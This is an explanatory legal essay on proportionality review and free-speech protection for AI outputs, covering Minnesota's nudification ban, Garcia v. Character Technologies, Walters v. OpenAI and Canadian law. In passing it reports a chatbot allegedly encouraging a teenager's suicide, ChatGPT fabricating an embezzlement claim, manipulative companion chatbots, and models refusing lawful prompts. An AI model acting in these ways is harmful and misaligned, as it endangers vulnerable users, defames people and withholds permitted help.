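# Constitutional proportionality review of legal restrictions on AI outputs

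## What is proportionality review, and what would it be reviewing?

Proportionality review is the method most of the world's constitutional courts use to decide whether a law that limits a right may stand. Judges ask whether the law pursues a good enough aim, and whether its means are suitable, necessary and not excessive. The method began in Germany and spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa and Israel. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, found that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main tenets. They counted the United States as a partial exception because its courts sort laws into tiers of scrutiny, though the strictest tier closely resembles proportionality.

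Governments have recently begun to regulate what AI models produce, and some of those laws are now reaching the courts. In May 2026, Minnesota passed the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image. This means making the image show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the person in the image can sue for damages. The law in effect requires a general image tool such as Grok Imagine, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to refuse when a user uploads a photograph and asks for that alteration.

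xAI sued on July 27, 2026, arguing that the law violates freedom of speech. Minnesota answers that it acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. xAI's main complaint is about breadth. The law has no exception for consent, for medical or artistic images, or for images that nobody ever shares. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who reads the law to mean that if she uploads a picture of herself in a sundress and asks for a bikini instead, Grok breaks the law by complying.

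Two courts have ruled so far on whether to suspend the law. On September 4 a federal judge refused, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither ruling explains how a court should decide whether such a law violates a right.

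### Coverage, justification and the burden of proof

Rights review has two stages. The court begins with coverage: does the activity fall within the right at all, and does the law limit it? The challenger has to show this. If the challenger succeeds, the court turns to justification, and now the state has to show that the limit is acceptable. Canada's constitution makes the split unusually plain. As Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains, the question of justification arises only after a court has found a limit on a right. The party defending the limit, generally the government, must then prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely right than wrong.

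A finding that the right covers some expression therefore doesn't settle whether a law restricting that expression is constitutional. Stone Sweet and Mathews give the example of child pornography. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2001 that a ban limited freedom of expression, then upheld most of it as a proportionate way to protect children. A court that works by categories can reach much the same result without balancing, by holding that such material is not protected expression.

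If freedom of expression covers a model's outputs, the state has to give reasons for restricting them and, usually, evidence. Otherwise, a legislature can order a chatbot to refuse almost anything without having to defend the order under that right.

The common view among lawyers is that the state bears the burden of proof throughout the justification stage. Some argue that once the state has shown a legitimate aim and a rational measure, the challenger should have to prove that the measure goes too far. The disagreement matters when nobody knows how well a filter works, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

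### The four steps

In its full form, justification has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The state may pursue this goal under its constitution.
2. **Suitability**, also called rational connection. The measure can actually advance the goal.
3. **Necessity**, or minimal impairment. No less restrictive measure would achieve the goal about as well.
4. **Final balancing.** The good that the measure does outweighs the harm to the right.

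Some courts assess the legitimate aim as part of the other steps. A law that fails the suitability or necessity step fails the review, so the judges need not go on to balancing.

A German case described by the legal theorist Alexy (2014) in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* illustrates the steps. It concerned a ban on puffed-rice sweets, many shaped like Easter rabbits or Santa Clauses, that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. Protecting shoppers from that mistake was a legitimate aim, and the ban was suitable because it kept the sweets off the market. But it failed the necessity step because, the Federal Constitutional Court held, a duty to label the sweets would protect shoppers equally well and interfere less with the manufacturers.

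Few laws fail at suitability, because almost any measure does some good. Alexy gives an example of one that did, a rule that required people who wanted to hunt only with falcons to pass a shooting test.

The necessity test matters more, and the two sides dispute what counts as working "about as well," since a milder alternative defeats the law only if it is roughly as effective. Labeling was enough for puffed rice because the mistake was the only harm. A label on a fake nude image would correct the viewer's mistake but leave most of the humiliation in place, so a labeling duty is not an equally good substitute for a ban. An exception for consent is a stronger alternative to Minnesota's rule. It would allow Tewson's bikini picture, but an image tool cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed, and a court would want to know how often users would lie about consent.

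Final balancing is the hardest step to pin down. Alexy's rule is that the greater the detriment to one principle, the greater must be the importance of satisfying the other. He also puts it as a formula:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

Here *i* is the right and *j* is whatever competes with it. In the numerator, *I* is how seriously the law interferes with the right, and in the denominator it is how seriously the competing interest would be harmed without the law. The *W* on the right-hand side is how much each principle matters in the abstract, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores seriousness as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). If the result is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the law stands. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

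He tests this on a case in which a satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression (4). In the context of an obviously silly series of jokes, it saw "born murderer" as at most a moderate harm to the officer (2). With the other factors equal, the result is at least 2, and the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. The court saw "cripple" as a serious harm (4), which makes the result 1, and the award for that insult stood.

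The reliability term matters when the law concerns AI. Suppose a filter interferes moderately with expression (2) to prevent a serious harm (4). The result is 0.5, so the law survives. If the court is only half as confident that the filter prevents the harm, the result doubles to 1, a stalemate. If its confidence halves again, the result is 2 and the law fails because the evidence is weaker, even though the law's aim and the burden on speech have not changed.

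Alexy accepts, up to a point, the objection that judges do not calculate. Each number in his formula stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", and somebody has to argue for it. The formula cannot settle a dispute about how serious an interference is, but it shows what the parties have to argue about. Some critics fear that rights will be lost when judges balance them against other interests, while others think that the method gives judges control over policy. Stone Sweet and Mathews defend it as the best position available to judges, but they concede that necessity and balancing openly expose judges as lawmakers.

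### What the laws restrict, and where

A legal restriction can apply at several points between the development of a model and the publication of its output. A developer first gathers training data. Atkinson and Morrison (2024) write in *Unsettled Law* that this usually amounts to trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text, patches of images or frames of video. The model learns from these to predict one part of the data from other parts, such as the next word from the words before it. Training produces the weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it. A company then puts an interface, such as a chat window, in front of the model. Many companies add a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it recognizes as forbidden. The last point is the published content, if the user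 shares the result.

**Output filters** work either by changing the model's weights, through further training until it declines certain requests, or by using a classifier to screen what goes in and out without changing the model. Statutes often prohibit a result and let the company choose the method. The ABA Journal reports that New Hampshire made it a violation of its child endangerment laws for a chatbot to "facilitate, encourage, offer [or] solicit" self-harm, violence, drug use or sexually explicit conduct. New York comes closer to prescribing a classifier, since it requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of self-harm and direct the user to crisis services. The free-speech group FIRE compares such rules with state social media laws, several of which courts have blocked.

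**Labeling duties** apply either at the interface or to the published content. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies at the interface. It requires developers of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI and, as *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes, to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Other labels are attached to the content, as a visible mark or a machine-readable signal in the file. Labels don't restrict what the model can produce. The objection to them is that the state is compelling someone to speak.

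**Bans on tools that make certain images** apply to the whole service. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota's law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology that enables it. An app that only undresses people in photographs has to close, while a general tool has to add a filter. Software that requires real technical or artistic skill is exempt, so an expert can still make by hand an image that Grok Imagine must refuse to generate.

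**Model-level capability restrictions** apply furthest from the output, to the training data or the weights. The law may require a developer to leave dangerous material out of training, or forbid the release of a model with certain capabilities. A court order could have a similar effect. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

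The earlier a restriction applies in building and running a model, the more lawful uses it is likely to block. If a classifier wrongly blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, the company can correct it the same week. If the model never learned the pharmacology, it can't help the nurse or a poisoner. But a classifier protects only while the model runs on the company's own machines, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The less restrictive measure may therefore also be less effective, and the necessity step requires comparing measures on both counts.

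### Whose right is it?

These laws can raise a constitutional problem even if the model has no rights, because three kinds of people or companies might have a claim.

The developer may say that the model, or what it produces, is the developer's own expression. xAI has made this argument against Colorado, whose AI law requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI argues in its complaint that developing an AI model is itself expressive.

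The user may speak through the tool, as a photographer speaks through a camera. For her bikini picture, for example, Tewson chose the photograph and the alteration, and Grok only made the change.

Listeners have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum stresses that users' access to chatbot output involves this right. She argues that without protection for outputs, nothing would stop a government from dictating which views on gender or marriage a chatbot may express.

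The same law can burden each of them quite differently. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI burdens the developer but not the listener, who gains information. A filter on medical answers may burden the developer slightly and the listener heavily. The nudification cases also involve the person in the photograph, whose privacy and dignity weigh in favor of the restriction, as the officer's did in the magazine case.

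### Voluntary filters and ordered ones

Most refusals users meet today come from company policy. In *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight leading models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals had become rare overall, but results varied: xAI's Grok 4 earned a perfect score, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically declined. They attribute much of the variation to the companies' design choices, but also link the Chinese models' poor results to the Chinese state's strict control over AI content.

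A refusal looks the same to the user whether the company chose it or the state ordered it, but constitutional rights generally bind the state and not private companies. A company that declines to write something is making an editorial or commercial decision, and it may have its own speech right to do so. The user can then go to a competitor. When the state orders the refusal, every provider within its reach has to comply, and the user has no lawful alternative.

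The legal status of a filter can therefore change when a law begins to require what it does. xAI says that Grok Imagine already has "rigorous protections" against nudified images of real people. Through July 31, 2026, those protections were xAI's own choice, and no court would have reviewed their proportionality. From August 1, Minnesota law required xAI to prevent such images, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each failure, and a court could review that requirement.

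Government pressure on a company falls between leaving it a free choice and giving it an order. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month later, Kentucky sued the maker of one chatbot. By May, some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

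Officials may try to persuade a company, and the company may agree with them. But if a threat left the company no real choice, a court can treat the resulting filter as the state's own act, because otherwise a government could use informal pressure to get what its constitution forbids it to enact. The state can then be worse off than if it had legislated, since many constitutions accept a limit on a right only if the law lays it down, and an official's hint does not meet that condition. Such pressure is hard to prove, however. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the eight companies discloses its training datasets or the later training in which it settles what counts as harmful speech, so an outsider who meets a refusal can rarely tell who wanted it.

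## Are AI outputs protected speech in the United States?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds courts as well as legislatures, and a court order to pay damages for harmful words would be a state penalty for those words. A company can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense when a private person sues over them. The best-known American rulings on AI outputs come from private suits like these, and they do not settle whether the First Amendment covers those outputs.

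### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations, which no trial ever tested. Judge Anne Conway had to assume they were true because the defendants asked her to dismiss the case before the court heard any evidence.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages twelve and up, lets people talk with chatbots called Characters, which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. He talked mainly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them and could not go a day without it. He quit the basketball team and spent more time alone. His parents took him to a therapist, who did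 not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Character what it would think if he came home right away. The reply encouraged him, and he died soon afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model. Character Technologies responded that the First Amendment barred every claim. Its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, cited earlier cases where courts had thrown out similar suits against media and technology companies, including suits over speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide.

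Conway ruled on May 21, 2025, and addressed the free-speech defense in two parts, starting with whose rights the company could invoke. Litigants ordinarily can't rely on other people's rights, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers whose customers stand to lose something. In 1976 it let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. Conway held that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' First Amendment rights, because Garcia's suit would restrict what they could receive.

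But the users' rights were at stake only if they were receiving speech, and here the company lost. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its Characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, and the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to both media. Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough. The company had to explain *how* chatbot output resembled those media in the respects that had earned them protection, such as communicating ideas. In her view the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that generates text.)

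Conway declined to end the case on First Amendment grounds before hearing evidence, and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, so the ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, guessed that the defense lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again.

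The case settled in January 2026, so no appellate court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, and FIRE filed a brief supporting an early appeal. The ruling does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

### Walters v. OpenAI and the suits still pending

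Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia judge had treated chatbot text much as she might have treated a newspaper's. ChatGPT had fabricated an account that named a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) lists her three grounds: the statement had no defamatory meaning, Walters could recover no damages, and, as a public figure, he could show neither negligence nor "actual malice". Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court derived that requirement from the First Amendment, so a judge who applies it is using free-speech law. But Cason did not address whether the output was speech, the question that stopped Conway.

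More suits are under way. In February 2026 a California court brought together about a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability actions against OpenAI. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. If the judge takes up the First Amendment dispute, the court will have to address the question that the Garcia settlement left open.

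### The developer's editorial choices

AI companies that claim outputs as their own speech rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined everything the laws covered. A majority nevertheless explained that selecting and arranging other people's speech in a compilation, as newspaper editors and parade organizers do, is itself expressive.

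Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, extends the idea to models. A developer selects the training data, whose range of views the outputs tend to reproduce, then sets the objectives of later training and decides what the model should refuse. His best example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry with Google, Barthold argues, because they understood that its choices had produced the images, and Google promptly changed those choices.

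The episode supports a narrower claim than his. Google had a policy on diversity, and the pictures that caused the scandal reflected it. It doesn't follow that Google was expressing anything when the same model explained how to descale a kettle. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) find the editorial argument plausible but worry that it may prove too much. They point out that a company's hiring and budgets also influence what it says, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those decisions.

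The main objection to protecting AI outputs as speech is that no human being intends the particular output. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised it in *Moody*, in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result). She reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model determines what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

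Two scholars had made similar objections before Barrett wrote, as Volokh and colleagues report. Lawrence Lessig argues that when an algorithm originates speech whose substance nobody programmed in advance in any meaningful sense, the speech does not belong to the people who made the algorithm. Dan Burk compares AI text to shapes in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where we may find meaning that nobody put there.

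The cloud comparison is the weaker of the two because, as Volokh and colleagues reply, developers design models, unlike clouds, to generate content that people understand, and train them to produce some kinds of it and avoid others. Lessig's point is harder to answer. Barthold tries to answer it with the examples of the painter Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would fall, and a library, where no one knows every view on the shelves. He says that if a human made a choice anywhere along the chain, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive. But Pollock could look at the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, while a developer usually never sees the answer that reaches the user.

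The developer's free speech claim seems strongest where an output follows closely from a decision by its staff, such as a refusal under a written policy or a tone they trained deliberately, and weakest where a user has steered a long conversation somewhere nobody at the company imagined. Volokh and colleagues accept that some models are carefully crafted to carry their makers' views, but they warn that sorting outputs by the degree of human involvement would require murky, case-by-case inquiries. They would rather not base the argument for First Amendment coverage on the developer at all.

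### What the ruling on SB 976 implies for generated text

The US District Court for the Northern District of California has since attempted that kind of sorting for social media. California's SB 976 generally bars platforms from showing minors feeds that draw on data about them, unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google asked the court to suspend these rules while their lawsuits continued. Judge Edward Davila refused on August 5, 2026, in the court's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

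Davila accepted that a platform expresses itself when it blocks content, because people write its community standards and a decision to exclude hate speech or nudity carries what he called a "moral valence". He saw no such judgment in a personalized feed, where software predicts what each user will like, comment on or watch to the end, and ranks posts accordingly. A feed that shows a child many cat videos does not reflect a view among the company's leaders that cats are good. The companies described their message as, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that they had left "this" blank and the user's data filled it in.

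The companies pointed out that their engineers design and monitor these systems and choose the goals. Davila rejected this argument, reasoning that human involvement in the process does not make a non-expressive message expressive. Barthold holds nearly the opposite view, that some human choice anywhere in the process is enough.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), objects that Davila based the ruling on a footnote in which the *Moody* majority said it was not considering such feeds, and on Barrett's unanswered question. Calvert, in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), says the ruling hurts both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)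 reported that Davila refused to suspend the rules in the meantime.

If other judges apply this reasoning to chatbots, a company's refusals will look like content moderation. People wrote the policy against helping with weapons, and it reflects their view of right and wrong. A law that forced the model to answer would override that view, much as the Florida and Texas laws would have overridden platforms' judgment by making them carry posts they disapproved of.

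It is less clear whether a chatbot's ordinary answers are the developer's protected speech. The chatbot generates what the user asks for, and its training may have rewarded answers that people liked. A court could conclude that the developer left the content of those answers open and the user determined it. On that view, the First Amendment would protect a company's decision not to discuss a subject but give the company little or no claim of its own over the answers its model generates.

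But the comparison has a serious flaw, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a video in a feed, has no outside author. Davila likened the feeds to "dumb pipes" that carry other people's speech. Whatever he decided about the ranking, the videos remained the protected speech of the people who filmed them, and the law left minors free to search for them. If a chatbot's answer is not the developer's expression, nobody's speech is at stake unless a court finds a user or listener with a claim.

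Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but a platform that adds its own material may lose some of that shield. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* suggests that the First Amendment should then protect the added material as the platform's own expression. The law firm thinks Davila's ruling puts that trade-off in doubt. An AI company could be liable for a model's words as their creator but unable to claim First Amendment protection for them as its own speech.

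### The user's own expression

If a user is speaking through an AI tool, a court can find that the First Amendment covers the output without deciding what the developer meant. Volokh and colleagues compare generative AI to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public. A person recording isn't saying anything yet, but the recording is material for later speech. People similarly use models to draft text they will edit and publish, fill gaps in an article, or research a subject they plan to write about.

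The comparison also answers an objection from Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who argue that AI material is unprotected because no human created it. A video recorder isn't human either, but its user chooses what to record, just as the user of a model chooses what to ask for.

The argument that users speak through a chatbot works well for Tewson's bikini picture and for a candidate who has a model draft a speech. It works less well for people who only want to read an answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is not speaking through the chatbot in any useful sense. Sewell did write his own messages, but Garcia complained about the chatbot's replies.

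### The right to receive information

For that reason Volokh and colleagues put most weight on the listener's right. They start from Supreme Court cases in which the source of the speech had a doubtful First Amendment claim or none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a federal law that held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee sent in a card asking for it, because the law burdened the addressee's rights. The publication in that case came from China, and Justice William Brennan noted in a concurrence that foreign governments might well have had no First Amendment rights to assert. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices and relied heavily on the customer's interest in knowing those prices.

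Readers can therefore have a right to receive speech even when its source has no right to speak. Volokh and colleagues add the example of dead authors. Courts sometimes hold that constitutional rights end at death, but a ban on Aristotle's works would still violate the rights of people who want to read them. They then imagine a state law that restricts AI output about abortion or climate change, or output that criticizes the government. Such a law would keep people from arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not any AI company was expressing itself.

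Manheim and Atik reply that the right to listen extends only to what humans communicate. No precedent rules this out, since the propaganda and the drug advertisements had human authors. Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the completion of somebody's right to speak, but he also cites passages in which the Court treats access to information as valuable in itself. Volokh and colleagues argue that the origin of a text doesn't matter, because the right rests on the text's value to the reader. Lessig offers as a counterexample a 2011 ruling that upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens, even though Americans might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that the ruling came from special rules about foreigners in elections, so it has little bearing on speech in general.

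Conway accepted the first half of the listener argument but not the second. Dobson Santiago thinks a court should ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, which it can judge by reading the text, rather than whether the machine spoke. In a footnote, Conway observed that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. Dobson Santiago points out that the appeals court did not rule on the rights of people who wanted to hear the cat.

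Goldman noticed that the listener argument also gave the defendants in Garcia a tactical advantage, because it let them avoid saying who had published the chatbot's words. A company that claims to be the publisher strengthens its free-speech defense but becomes easier to sue for defamation. Goldman otherwise thinks it obvious that words strung together are speech, but was uneasy about celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it for self-harm.

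A broader worry is that companies could use the argument to turn every consumer-protection law into a free-speech case, since almost any rule about a chatbot affects what somebody receives. Dobson Santiago cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) as a warning. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions and its use in marketing. Mei (2026) concludes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it causes. She deplores this result and fears that the First Amendment will become "a generalized veto on governance itself".

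People who favor coverage, like Branum, are more afraid of what governments would dictate without it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as an integral tool for communicating and for finding and creating knowledge. Barthold imagines a president who requires every model to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. A court could take both this fear and Mei's seriously by covering AI outputs but striking down restrictions on them less readily.

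### Is the output just part of a product?

Conway also allowed much of Garcia's case to proceed under product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Courts generally refuse to apply this law to words and ideas. One court, for example, had rejected a claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But Conway noted that a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a suit by someone a driver had hit. The plaintiff said that the app had distracted the driver, and the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. Conway concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

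The design issues, in her view, were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the programming that gave Characters human mannerisms. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content.

Barthold objects that a book is also a product. Its maker may have to pay if the binding explodes, but not if the message upsets a reader, and a chatbot exists to produce messages. Goldman considers the distinction illusory because nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing its output. He cites an Illinois ruling on the game Roblox, in which the court thought "addictive" just meant that the game was engaging.

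Goldman overstates this for some items on Conway's list. A judge can tell whether an app checks ages or has a report button without reading any conversations. But the human mannerisms included both an animation that made a Character appear to be typing, which looks like design, and words such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which the model generated as part of its text.

Dobson Santiago, who defends the distinction between regulating a product and regulating speech, admits that it is weakest in the cases that matter. A lawnmower without a blade guard has a defect unrelated to speech, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative language, the language is the defect. He argues that courts should ignore a rule's label and ask what the rule targets. Under that test, a requirement to check users' ages has a fair chance of counting as product regulation.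 An order that a model refuse to discuss some subject targets the content of its output, even if the legislature calls the order a safety standard.

### Unlawful speech and the problem of intent

Even if the First Amendment covers AI outputs, a restriction on them may still be justified, and some kinds of speech remain punishable. People can be liable for defamation, fraud, and inciting imminent lawless action, whether or not they use an AI model.

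The law on these wrongs is hard to apply to AI outputs because courts usually define them partly by the speaker's state of mind. Incitement requires that the speaker intend the lawless action. Fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, told so that somebody will rely on it. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove actual malice. Volokh and colleagues doubt that current AI programs have a self to express or are even trying to communicate, so the model has no obvious state of mind for a court to examine. A court could look instead to the people at the company that developed the model, but typically none of them knew of the output before the user read it.

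Applied literally, these tests could leave almost no one liable for what a model generates. A developer's distance from the output makes it easy to deny intending what the output says, even though it also makes it hard to claim the output as the developer's own speech. OpenAI benefited from that distance in Walters, where the plaintiff could not establish fault.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements that its AI tools generated about him, and is trying to get around the difficulty of proving actual malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines his theory, which uses a chatbot's alleged revelations about Google as evidence against the company. A court should be wary of this evidence because Starbuck himself alleges that Google's tools generate falsehoods, and an output about what Google knew might also be false.

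The user's intent and the developer's knowledge are better places to look for fault. Someone who has a model write a fraudulent email intends the fraud, and ordinary law can deal with that person. If a man tells a developer that its model keeps falsely accusing him of embezzlement, and the developer does nothing, it can no longer claim ignorance of that falsehood. The Florida State University case is harder because OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Much would depend on what the conversations contained and whether anyone at the company, or any monitoring system it ran, had flagged them.

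A law that made AI developers liable for every unlawful output, regardless of fault, would resemble a rule the Supreme Court rejected in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books, even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that a bookseller responsible for every book in the shop would narrow his selection, and customers would lose access to lawful books as well. A developer is in a worse position than a bookseller, who can read his stock. The developer cannot inspect outputs that do not exist until a user asks for them, so its safest response would be a much broader filter, which would block many lawful outputs too.

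A negligence standard lies between these extremes, making developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. The Supreme Court already lets private individuals recover for defamation on that basis. Conway used a similar idea when she held that Character Technologies, by releasing its app, had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. Barthold objects that when the product is speech, a duty of care is a duty to censor. Such a duty does encourage censorship, but how much depends on what counts as reasonable care, and therefore on how many harmful outputs a filter would have caught and how many lawful ones it would have blocked.

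## Are AI outputs protected expression in Canada and Europe?

Judge Conway would not treat Character.AI's output as speech until the company explained why it qualified. A Canadian or European judge would probably settle that question faster, because courts there count almost any communication as expression and do the harder analysis when deciding whether a restriction is justified.

### The Canadian test

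Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives everyone "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression". The Supreme Court of Canada set out what counts as expression in *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), after a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. The Court held that the advertisements were expression, because expression is any activity that "conveys or attempts to convey meaning". It then upheld the ban as a justified limit.

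Courts now ask three questions, which Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(b)* sets out:

1. Does the activity have expressive content?
2. Does its method or location remove the protection?
3. Does the government's action restrict the expression, in purpose or effect?

Courts first decide whether the restricted activity is protected expression, and very few activities fail this step. Canadian courts have held that picketing, voting, falsehoods, hate speech, child pornography and the noise of a club's loudspeaker qualify, but that selling cigarettes and coloring margarine yellow do not.

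The main methods of expression that section 2(b) excludes are violence and threats of violence, so it does not protect a user who has a model write a death threat. The exclusion depends on the form of the expression, not on how harmful its meaning is, so section 2(b) still covers hate speech. It would probably cover a nudified photograph too, and the government would then have to justify a Canadian copy of Minnesota's law.

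On the third question, a law whose purpose is to restrict what people can say, or which messages they can access, infringes section 2(b) for that reason alone. A law requiring chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide is one example. If a law restricts expression only as a side effect, the challenger must also show that the expression helps people seek the truth, take part in public decisions or find personal fulfillment. The Justice Department says the Supreme Court does not enforce this requirement very strictly.

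After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, critics faulted OpenAI for not telling the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the resulting proposals to regulate AI threaten freedom of expression as well as privacy. A duty to report dangerous conversations would not prohibit any speech, so a challenger would have to argue that it limits expression indirectly, because people who expect the police to read their chats will ask fewer questions.

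Section 2(b) also protects the right to say nothing, so a labeling duty can limit expression.

### A prompt, an image and a reply

A user's prompt is easy to classify as protected expression because the user is trying to convey meaning. It does not matter that only a machine receives the prompt, since section 2(b) can cover expression that nobody receives or understands. *Would Banning Children from Social Media and AI Be Constitutional?* (2026), a post from the Centre for Free Expression, a research center at Toronto Metropolitan University, considers proposals to keep children under 16 off social media and AI chatbots. It also concludes that section 2(b) would cover speaking to a chatbot.

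An image made at a user's direction is nearly as easy a case for protection. Canadian courts generally treat the medium as part of the message, so a political cartoon does not lose protection because the cartoonist typed a description instead of drawing. The connection between the user and the message is weaker if the user asked only for "something funny" and the model supplied the joke. But posting the picture is itself an attempt to convey meaning.

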